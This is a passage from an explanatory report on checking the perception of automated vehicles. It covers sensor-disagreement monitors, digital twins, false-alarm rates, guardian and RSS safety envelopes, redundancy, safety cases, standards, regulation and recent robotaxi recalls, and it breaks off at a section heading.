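When two sensors disagree, the monitor doesn't know which one is wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, address this with a diagnostic graph, which links each comparison to the faults that could make it fail. One version of their method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the failed comparisons. With a camera, a lidar and a radar it works like this:

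| What happens | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the camera misses a deer | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera is wrong |
| Camera and lidar both miss it | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar is wrong |

The explanation in the bottom row is false, because the radar is the only sensor that found the deer.

Another version uses probabilities. For each fault that a comparison covers, let *p* be the probability that the fault makes the comparison fail, and *a* the probability of a false alarm when the fault is absent. The comparison then passes with probability

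product of (1 − *p*) for every fault present and (1 − *a*) for every fault absent

If *p* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.01, and only the camera misses the deer, the camera–lidar comparison passes with probability 0.1 × 0.99, or about 10 per cent. If both sensors miss it, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But two lists that both lack the deer agree, so the comparison passes. Under the formula, a pass therefore counts as strong evidence against a shared miss, when it should be hardly any evidence.

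Antonante and colleagues tested the method in simulation on the perception software of Baidu's Apollo. They used 18 comparisons, covering missing objects, positions and classes for each pair of four object lists: camera, lidar, radar and the fused list that combines them. Ten difficult scenarios included an overturned truck and a pedestrian hidden behind a parked one. The simulator supplied the true objects, so they could check every diagnosis. These are the results for 165 test moments:

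| Method | Correct about each possible fault | Correct about whether any fault exists |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic diagnostic graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| In each failed comparison, blame the less reliable source | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| In each failed comparison, blame both sources | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The graph located faults only slightly better than a fixed ranking of the sensors did, and it was worse at detecting whether there was a fault at all. A car that has to decide whether to slow down first needs to detect whether there is a fault. Antonante and colleagues recommend using the simpler methods to detect faults and the graph to locate them, which helps engineers with repairs.

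They also calculated how many simultaneous faults a graph is guaranteed to locate. For Apollo, the number is five if a comparison fails whenever one of its faults is present, three if it may pass when all of them are present, and none if it may pass despite any fault. Real comparisons can easily be of the last kind. The comparison for missing objects only counts the objects in each list, so it still passes if the camera misses a pedestrian and reports a non-existent one elsewhere.

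In a separate scenario, held out of the training data, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar missed it. The alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. A car that resumed its speed whenever an alarm ended could still have hit the deer.

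### Digital twins that predict the next state

Awaad, Elged and colleagues, in *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, used a digital twin offline, to simulate Apollo with a rule monitor attached. A twin can also run alongside a vehicle as a monitor, in which case it repeats four steps:

1. The vehicle sends the twin its measured state, such as position, speed and steering angle.
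2. The twin's model predicts the state at the next measurement.
3. Software subtracts the prediction from the new measurement. The difference is called the residual.
4. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 10 metres per second and measures the distance ten times a second. If the last measurement was 30 metres, the twin predicts that the next will be 29. The perception system measures 29.3, so the residual is 0.3 metres. Suppose measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, or 0.6 metres. The residual is below the threshold, so there is no alarm. A measurement of 31 metres would trigger one.

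The threshold doesn't catch errors that grow slowly. If the distance error grows by 5 centimetres with each measurement, and each prediction starts from the latest measurement, the residual stays far below 0.6 metres while the total error reaches 5 metres in ten seconds. Predicting further ahead would reveal this drift, but the model's own errors also grow the further ahead it predicts.

The right threshold depends on the noise, which can change. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Runtime Monitoring Using Environment-Aware Digital Twins*, Woodcock, Gomes and colleagues (2021) therefore include a noise model in the digital twin. Their example is an agricultural vehicle that follows a straight line, and all their data are simulated. They ran 10,000 simulations with random measurement and control errors, and recorded how far and for how long the vehicle strayed beyond a 0.1-metre limit.

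The proposed monitor first compares the recent noise in each signal with the noise assumed in the simulations. If the two differ too much, the simulations no longer apply and engineers have to repeat them. The monitor then compares the vehicle's actual excursions with the simulated ones and alerts the user if they don't match. It would therefore alert the user to an unusually long excursion, but not to a brief one of the expected size.

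Two experiments used a real TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot with a lidar. In *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty*, Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues (2024) ran a digital twin of the robot on a remote computer to monitor it. They specified monitors for braking distance, speed and faulty lidar readings, but tested only the speed monitor. The robot drove over a yoga mat with objects underneath, and the twin raised the commanded speed when the robot fell behind. The mean squared difference between commanded and actual speed fell by 41 per cent, which means the typical difference fell by about 23 per cent, from 0.041 to 0.032 metres per second.

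*A Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Analysis and Mitigation for Autonomous Robots* (Boudjadar and Frasheri, 2025) presents a more capable twin for the same robot. This twin also fills in lidar readings when something blocks the sensor. They report that it handled 70 per cent of the disturbances in time. Most of its replies took 0.14 to 0.2 seconds. Some took 0.25 seconds, longer than the 0.2 seconds between the robot's measurements, and some corrections came late.

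None of these twins ran on a road car, and none of the experiments involved detecting pedestrians. The experiments show that a twin can detect wheel slip or a blocked sensor, which are much simpler problems than a missed pedestrian.

### When the twin inherits the error

A twin that gets its information from the car's own detector can't reveal what the detector missed. If the detector misses a pedestrian twice in a row, the twin's prediction and the new detection both show an empty road, so the residual is zero.

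Betzer and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Their first method for measuring the robot's actual speed relied on its wheel sensors. When the wheels turned but the robot stood still, the method showed movement, so the measured speed appeared to match the commanded speed. They solved this by calculating the robot's position from the lidar alone.

The later twin is circular in a different way. When the lidar fails, the twin estimates the missing distances from the last good reading and the robot's speed, but it also estimates the speed from changes in the lidar distances. If the robot starts to slip while something blocks the lidar, neither estimate can correct the other. The method also assumes that obstacles don't move, so a person who steps in front of the blocked sensor won't appear in the reconstructed readings.

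A twin on a car would need information that doesn't pass through the monitored detector. A map could supply the positions of traffic lights and kerbs, but the positions of pedestrians could only come from another sensor or another road user.

### Why most alarms would be false

A monitor that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1 per cent of those checks produce a false alarm, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. If one image in a million contains a dangerous miss and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these, it raises about 1,100 false alarms for every dangerous miss it catches.

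| Per hour of driving | Number |
|---|---|
| Images checked | 36,000 |
| Images with a dangerous miss | 0.036 |
| Correct alarms | 0.0324 |
| False alarms | 36 |

Only about 0.09 per cent of alarms (0.0324/36.0324), or one in 1,100, are correct, even though the monitor classifies about 99.9 per cent of images correctly. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per million images, or one false alarm every 31 hours.

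The three-standard-deviation threshold in the twin example would do worse. If the noise follows a bell curve, 0.27 per cent of measurements would exceed it by chance, causing about 97 false alarms an hour.

A car that braked hard 36 times an hour would be dangerous, so a monitor like this can't be used to trigger emergency stops. Its alarms can still be useful for choosing recordings to label, because an image with an alarm is about 900 times as likely to contain a dangerous miss as an image picked at random.

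### Reducing false alarms without reacting too late

One remedy is to react only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. But a reflection on a wet road can make two sensors disagree for a second or more. If the 36 false alarms an hour came in three bursts of 12, there would still be three false reactions an hour.

Requiring two different monitors to agree also helps. If each has the error rates above and their errors are independent, false alarms fall to 0.036 an hour and about 45 per cent of alarms are real, but the share of dangerous misses caught falls from 90 to 81 per cent. Heavy rain could disturb both monitors at once, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller.

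Developers can also ignore objects far from the car's path, as Aslam and colleagues do, or choose a mild reaction that does little harm if the alarm is false. The correction that Miao and colleagues tested in 2026 needs no alarm because it always controls the car for the riskiest state consistent with the perception output.

Waiting for more evidence uses up time. In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h had about 1.4 seconds to detect a pedestrian who stepped out. Antonante and colleagues ran their comparisons every 0.3 seconds, so waiting for three failures in a row could take 0.9 seconds. A reply from a remote twin could add another 0.25 seconds. Even if the monitor noticed the first missed detection, that would leave only about 0.25 seconds.

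### Testing the monitor

Developers have to test a monitor as well as the network it checks, and a good score in difficult scenarios can mislead them. In the Apollo trial, 85 per cent of the faults that the probabilistic graph reported were real, but the scenarios were designed to cause faults. Faults are much rarer in ordinary driving, so a far smaller share of the reports would be correct there at the same false-alarm rate. The graph also found only 67 per cent of the faults that occurred.

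A company with a fleet can measure false alarms fairly easily. By the rule of three, about 90 hours without one would show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 30 hours.

Measuring how many dangerous misses the monitor catches is much harder. Catching 29 out of 29 independent misses would support a rate of at least 90 per cent with the same confidence. But if one image in a million contains a dangerous miss and each miss lasts a second, a miss occurs only about once every 280 hours. Collecting 29 would take about 8,000 hours, and someone would have to find them without relying on the monitor, for example by checking recordings against a better reference sensor.

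Testers can check a monitor more quickly by planting faults, such as deleting a pedestrian from the camera's object list in a recording and seeing whether the monitor raises an alarm. They should also delete the pedestrian from both the camera and lidar lists, because a monitor that compares the two will easily catch an error in only one of them.

Cheng and colleagues stress that the design of a monitor for unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on having examples from outside the conditions the network was trained for. If engineers use pictures of snow to set the alarm threshold, success on other pictures of snow is little evidence that the monitor will detect smoke. Engineers should keep whole types of unfamiliar input, such as smoke or flooding, for the final test, as they should with types of failure that a search finds.

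## Can the rest of the vehicle limit the harm of a perception error?

A late detection does less harm if the car is going slowly. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who appears 10 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h hits her at about 36 km/h, but one travelling at 30 km/h stops 3 metres short. The lower speed helps even if no monitor noticed the error. Engineers can also build in other limits, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead that applies whatever the learned driver outputs. Most of these limits still depend on perception for the positions of other road users.

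### A simple guardian for a complex driver

In a guardian architecture, a complex learned system drives the car, and a much simpler program, the guardian, can override it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that nobody can check the learned system thoroughly, so engineers write the guardian as ordinary software that they can check, and base the safety argument on it. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* also proposes guardians, as one of three ideas inspired by chip design.

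This works best when the guardian has its own reliable information. For example, if a drone must stay inside a block of airspace, the guardian can compare the drone's position from a conventional navigation system with the boundary and turn the drone back. This check uses no learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that conditions could be similarly easy for some road vehicles, such as a shuttle bus with its own separate track.

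In mixed traffic, the guardian needs the positions of other road users. If it takes them from the learned system's object list, it will miss every object that system misses. If it uses simple radar and emergency braking instead, it may react late and brake hard, and it will cover only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency-braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

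They therefore recommend several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within limits and a third shuts it down. In a car, a safety function with learned perception would check the learned driver, and a conventional emergency brake would back up both. The safety argument can't depend on the safety function, but that function should make hard braking rare. The layers also have to work together, because otherwise the emergency brake may interrupt a safe manoeuvre that the learned driver has planned close to an obstacle.

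### The safe distance behind another car

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the best-known rules for a guardian, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS defines a safety envelope, a set of distances and speeds that the car must keep to whatever the planner proposes.

To find the safe distance behind another car, assume the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably could, at *B*. The follower has speed *v* and response time *ρ*. In the worst case it is still accelerating at *a* during that time, so it travels *vρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *aρ*. It then brakes at a gentler rate *b*. If the leader's initial speed is *u*, the safe distance is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's:

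*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

A negative result counts as zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the follower brakes more gently than the leader, so once their speeds are equal, the gap only shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The follower accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The follower covers 10.25 metres during its response time, reaches 21 metres per second and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The leader stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 40.4 metres.

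Whenever the gap falls below this distance, the follower must respond within 0.5 seconds by braking at 4 or more until the gap is safe again. Each time the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for this response, so the follower never hits the leader, provided the leader doesn't brake harder than 8 or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the rules for two cars in one lane, travelling in the same or opposite directions. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes RSS more as a way to break safety down into conditions that engineers can check than as advice on driving.

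The guarantee is that the car won't cause a collision, but it could still be involved in one. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car pass at normal speed, and don't hold it responsible if she steps out too late for it to stop. They also let the car assume that a child hidden behind a parked car won't run out. This keeps traffic moving, but the guarantee then leaves out one of the most important cases in towns.

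### Reasonable assumptions and their price

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the example above. The last column gives the number of cars that could pass in an hour if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the safe distance.

| Assumption | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
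| As above | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Follower can brake at 6 | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| Leader may brake at 10 | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| Leader may stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |
| Follower is on ice and can brake only at 2 | 95.5 m | 720 |

Critics of conservative envelopes reasonably object that if a guardian always allowed for the worst case, it would slow traffic, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap in front of the car, making it drop back. A gap of 1.5 seconds between cars would allow about 2,060 cars an hour, and many drivers leave less. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn that over-defensive driving confuses other drivers, and they want regulators to help set the envelope's values.

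*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that if a car always kept the following distance needed on an icy hill, few people would want to use it. It proposes dividing the ODD into small regions called micro-ODDs, each with its own limits and proof. The remaining risk is that the car applies the wrong limits, for example by treating an icy bridge as a dry road.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out which assumptions developers must make about other road users in common situations. These include the maximum braking of a car ahead, the maximum speed of a pedestrian crossing the road, and how quickly that pedestrian may change direction. In a presentation of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

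The draft gives the limits as symbols, so developers must choose the numbers. IEEE found only two precedents in regulations. A German rule lets a car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, and a United Nations rule treats braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. For pedestrians, the research IEEE reviewed gives maximum speeds from 1.8 metres per second for walking to 12.4 for running. In 1.5 seconds, a pedestrian would cover 2.7 metres at the lower speed and 18.6 metres at the higher. A car that allowed for the higher speed would have to brake for people far from the road, but if it allowed only for walking, it could hit a child running after a ball.

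According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, the standard also doesn't cover perception or prediction errors, and it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Checking each decision of a learned driver

Software called a shield can also check a learned driving policy's decisions before the car carries them out. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) presents one built for policies trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated motorway.

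At each step, the learned driver ranks its possible actions, such as speeding up or changing lanes. The shield copies the current positions and speeds into a formal model of the traffic. Starting with the top-ranked action, the shield uses a model checker to search for a way the action could bring the time to collision with any vehicle below 2 seconds. If it finds one, the shield tries the next action. The car carries out the first action that passes. The search is fast because it starts from the current situation and looks ahead only to the next check. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) had already proposed a similar way to reduce computation, in which a shield uses the time between two decisions to calculate how risky each next action would be.

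Tran and colleagues report that the shield effectively prevented collisions on one-lane and three-lane roads, with only a minor loss of efficiency. On its own, the 2-second rule doesn't exclude short gaps, because time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, which makes it infinite for two cars 5 metres apart at the same speed. Whether the shield rejects such a gap depends on how far ahead it predicts and how hard the lead car can brake in its model. The simulator gave the shield traffic data directly, so the experiments didn't test camera perception.

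The controller has to make the car follow the chosen path. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examines this step in the driving software Autoware. The controller's full equations were too complicated to verify directly, so Ishii used a simpler model of a vehicle heading for a point on its path. Using the tool KeYmaera X, Ishii proved that the vehicle in this model stays within a narrow band and can reach the point at about the right speed.

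The proof applies to Autoware only while the software meets the model's conditions, so he checked these in recordings of 163 simulated trips in Tokyo's Shinjuku district. He divided the trips into between about 2,000 and 2,800 short stretches per simulator. These are the results when the car had to come within 0.2 metres of the point and 0.8 metres per second of the target speed:

| Stretch of driving | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
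|---|---|---|
| Didn't meet the starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Met all conditions, reached the point | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions, missed the point | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a condition, reached the point | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition, missed the point | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The proof shows only that some sequence of accelerations reaches the point, not that Autoware will choose it, so the zeros are encouraging. But the proof didn't cover between 16 and 23 per cent of the stretches, and the table omits trips that produced no recording because planning or control failed (7 in one simulator and 19 in the other). The result also covers only path-following, so if perception misses a pedestrian and the planned path leads through her, a controller that follows the path perfectly will still hit her.

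### When the guardian's information is wrong

The safe-distance formula needs the leader's speed and the gap. If perception reports the leader's speed as 22 metres per second when it is 20, the formula gives a safe distance of 35.1 metres instead of 40.4, and an extra margin of about 5 metres would make up for the error. If perception doesn't report the leader at all, the formula has neither input and sets no limit. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore criticise RSS and similar safety functions for relying on the same object list as the driver.

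Several researchers have tried to account for uncertain perception in the rules. In a version of RSS that Hoss and colleagues describe, perception outputs a set of possible situations, and the car may take only actions that are safe in all of them. If an object could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, for example, the car must keep a safe distance for both. If the set contains the true situation with 99.9 per cent probability, the action is safe with at least that probability. This resembles the perception contracts described earlier. In *Multi-Uncertainty Aware Autonomous Cooperative Planning* (2024), the required distance grows as the detector's confidence score falls.

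The inputs to the formula may come from a network. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers estimates of the road friction under the leader, which determines how hard the leader can brake. If the true friction coefficient is 0.8 and a network estimates 0.4, the calculated safe distance in the example falls from about 40 metres to 14. The car would follow far too closely even though it had detected the leader perfectly.

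These versions help with objects that perception has at least partly detected. To allow for objects that it misses completely, a method needs the probability of a miss. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) uses a detector's recall and delay to calculate how far a vehicle can safely travel. With a recall of 90 per cent, the first detection takes 1.1 images on average, but only if misses in successive images are independent, which they often aren't. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) uses the probability of detecting a hazard at each position relative to a robot to bound the risk over a whole journey. For a car, someone would still have to measure these probabilities in the conditions where it drives.

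### Redundant sensors and shared causes

A second sensor can find what the first one missed. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel, each with its own network, both miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. If 1 per cent of each channel's misses have a cause that also makes the other channel miss her, the joint rate is

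0.01 × 1/10,000 + (0.99 × 1/10,000)² ≈ 1/1,000,000

This is about 100 times the independent rate, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

Shared causes also make it much harder to prove that the system is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one dangerous perception error in a billion hours. They propose a majority vote among three subsystems based on different technologies, and argue that testing each for roughly 100,000 hours would be enough. For example, two channels that fail independently would meet the target if each failed at most once in about 32,000 hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes about 95,000 hours without a failure. If 1 per cent of failures are shared, each channel may fail only once in 10 million hours, which takes 30 million hours to confirm.

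Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that bad weather causes different errors in cameras and lidar. In fog, for example, a camera may miss a real car while the lidar reports a false object because particles reflect its pulses. But fog and smoke also weaken the pulses returning from real objects, so both sensors can miss the same distant pedestrian. Radar works much better in fog, though metal objects can cause errors.

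Different sensors can also fail together for reasons other than weather. If engineers train both networks on recordings of the same trips, both may miss the kinds of road user that those trips lack. The software that combines the sensors' data can also cause a shared failure. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and its lidar 5.2 seconds before. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, so the tracker never established her path. They suggest that a separate safety function could ignore an object's class and keep a cautious distance from any object.

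They also conclude that testing cannot feasibly confirm strong independence. In 100,000 hours, each channel in the calculation above would fail about three times, too few to show whether 1 per cent of failures coincide. Testers can at least look for shared causes by running both channels in smoke, or with types of road user that are absent from the training data, and counting how often both miss the same object.

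### Restricting the ODD and stopping safely

A developer can remove some shared causes of error, such as fog, by excluding them from the ODD. It can also limit the car's speed to suit the distance at which perception is reliable, which protects people the detector finds late but not people it misses entirely. For example, a car with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared can stop within 60 metres from 72 km/h. If its detector is reliable only up to 30 metres at night, the limit is about 49 km/h.

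Such limits make the service less available, and if customers drive themselves on foggy days instead, part of the risk moves to human drivers. The car also has to detect when it is leaving its ODD. If fog thickens during a trip or a monitor raises an alarm, the car needs a fallback manoeuvre, usually slowing down, pulling over or stopping in its lane.

Stopping is usually safe for a train but may not be for a car. Suppose an automated car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for an object that isn't there, and a human driver is following 20 metres behind at the same speed. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 8 m/s², the cars collide. If the automated car brakes at only 4 m/s², the same reaction and braking by the driver prevent a collision. Gentle braking is therefore a better response to an uncertain detection, but it may be too weak if the object is real.

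Where a car stops also matters, because stopping in a motorway lane, on a level crossing or in a smoke-filled tunnel may put it in more danger than continuing slowly. A car can also create risk for others without hitting anything. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. If smoke from a large fire triggers the same fallback in every car nearby, those cars could block the streets that fire engines need.

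Pulling over is often safer than stopping in the lane, but the car needs working perception to find a clear space and check for cyclists. After a collision, even a short move to the kerb can be dangerous if someone is under the car. Developers therefore have to test each fallback with the sensor failures that would trigger it, and decide when the car should stay where it is and wait for a remote assistant.

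## How is the evidence turned into a decision to release, and how have those decisions held up?

Tests, monitors and a safety envelope never eliminate the risk of a perception error, so somebody at the company has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. Developers set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Recalls and investigations since late 2025 partly show how well these decisions have worked.

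### A short safety case for pedestrians

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis on town streets at up to 50 km/h. Its main claim is that the cars will injure pedestrians no more often than average drivers do on the same streets. It might divide this into four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car can stop for anyone it detects at least 20 metres away | Braking calculations and track tests | The road grips as well as the track did | People who step out closer than that |
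| The camera network detects people in time in all but one of 1,000 encounters | 3,000 independent encounters without a failure | The test streets resemble the real ones, and the labels include everyone | Wheelchair users, people lying down |
| The lidar finds 99 of every 100 people the camera misses | Recordings of camera misses | The sensors' misses rarely share a cause | Smoke, or training data from the same trips |
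| The car drives only in the conditions tested | Weather limits and a runtime monitor | The car can tell when conditions change | A local hazard that no forecast includes |

The argument that leads from these rows to the main claim includes some arithmetic. Suppose a car encounters ten pedestrians a mile and has to brake for one in 100 of them. The expected number of collisions per mile is then

10 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

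In Waymo's human benchmark, average drivers have a crash that injures a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles. If every collision causes an injury, the evidence doesn't support the main claim, although each row looks adequate on its own. The company could try to show that the camera fails in at most one of 2,900 encounters, which would take about 8,700 encounters without a failure.

The lidar claim is harder to support. By the rule of three, supporting it takes about 300 cases in which the camera missed a person, with the lidar detecting the person every time. At one camera miss per 1,000 encounters, collecting those cases would take 300,000 encounters. If the lidar misses one in ten of the people the camera misses, the expected collision rate rises to one per 100,000 miles. Writing out the argument lets an assessor see which number to question, though it doesn't improve the evidence.

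An assessor can still overlook a case that nobody listed. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported one in a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). In rare cases, a Zoox car that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could drive off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. Zoox argued that the risk didn't arise at higher speeds, partly because its software was very unlikely to lose track of a person while the car was moving. The four claims above are about detecting people ahead in time to stop, so a company could support all of them and its cars could still have this fault.

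### What the standards leave open

Five documents guide most of this work. None of them says how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

| Document | Main content for a learned component | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Analysis of faults, with stricter test methods for more dangerous ones, including branch and MC/DC coverage of code | What to use instead for a network, since one image runs nearly all its code |
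| ISO 21448 (2022) | A search for weaknesses and triggering conditions, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | The criterion for "acceptable" |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements for the component and its data, analysis of its errors, an assurance argument and monitoring in use | Which measures to use, and what values are good enough |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Safe design, verification and validation of the whole ADS | The risk criteria and the amount of testing |
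| UL 4600 (first published in 2020) | A safety case that covers machine learning among many other topics, independent assessment, and indicators to check the case after release | The pass marks |

At its strictest level, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. It has no equivalent target for a network that fails to detect a person while running without a fault.

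Leaving the number open makes sense because a campus shuttle at 20 km/h can tolerate later detections than a lorry on a motorway. But it also means that the company that wants to release the vehicle sets its own pass mark. Independent assessment helps, but without an agreed threshold an assessor can check only whether the company's choice is reasonable and whether the evidence meets it.

### What the law requires

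The first global rules for ADS are close to taking effect but aren't yet in force. A United Nations forum on vehicle regulations voted for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also describes them as adopted, but in its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls the main regulation a draft. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months, so the earliest date is about 30 January 2027.

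The rules require manufacturers to show, through a safety case and a safety management system, that their ADS doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on these and on monitoring after release than on pass-or-fail criteria, according to a session report on the website GlobalAutoRegs. A parallel text for countries that don't approve vehicle types in advance, such as the United States, also requires virtual, track and road tests, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In September, officials were still revising the guidance on how to interpret the rules. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

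The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which at first covered only small production series. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 suggests a criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the rate for human drivers in the United States. Confirming it from driving data alone would take about 750 million miles without a death.

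Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes drunk driving. But the standard isn't numerical, and nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

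US federal law does not require approval before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which include no general driving test for an ADS. NHTSA can seek a recall if it later finds a defect. The agency aims to finalise standards for driving competence before the current presidential term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

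States can add their own conditions. In April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved rules that require companies to drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). This threshold is low. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, a driver would have about a 91 per cent chance of covering 50,000 miles without a reported crash. A vehicle that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39 per cent chance.

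### Reading a recall

American law therefore leaves much of the checking until after release, when recall filings are one of the main public records of what went wrong. The filings describe faults that someone detected, but they don't show how often the cars fail. A software recall usually covers every vehicle that had the software. Waymo's three recalls below cover 3,067, 3,791 and 3,871 vehicles, nearly all of them probably the same cars. A company that searches its records carefully may also file more recalls than one that doesn't.

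The table separates the causes in five cases. This is partly inference, because the companies left the recall form's cause field empty in all four filings.

| Case | Perception | Decision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | Detected the bus | Drove on to avoid blocking it or another vehicle | No known error |
| Waymo and a school bus, 12 January 2026 | Uncertain about the bus's signals | Followed a wrong answer | Remote assistant gave the wrong answer |
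| Waymo and a flooded road, April 2026 | Detected the water | Slowed down but drove in | No known error |
| Waymo and freeway construction, April and May 2026 | Failed to recognise some closures | May have put other hazards first | No known error |
| Zoox and smoke, June 2026 | May not have detected heavy smoke | Entered a fire scene, then braked hard | Nobody had put cones around the scene |

A test that scored only object detection might have passed the cars in the first and third cases.

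### A school bus that the car had detected

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars usually did so, until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predict other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Waymo describes this in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. One car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

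The feature for priority vehicles was old and had not caused this behaviour before, so testing only the new prediction module could easily have missed the fault. A coverage table could also have missed it, because "school bus with stop arm extended" would count as covered once a car had stopped for one. A simulated test that kept the arm extended for a minute, with other vehicles waiting, and failed any car that moved would probably have caught the fault. A guardian with a fixed rule against moving while the arm is out would probably have caught it too, since perception had detected the bus. Both suggestions are inferences, because Waymo hasn't published which tests the release passed.

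### When the remote assistant is wrong

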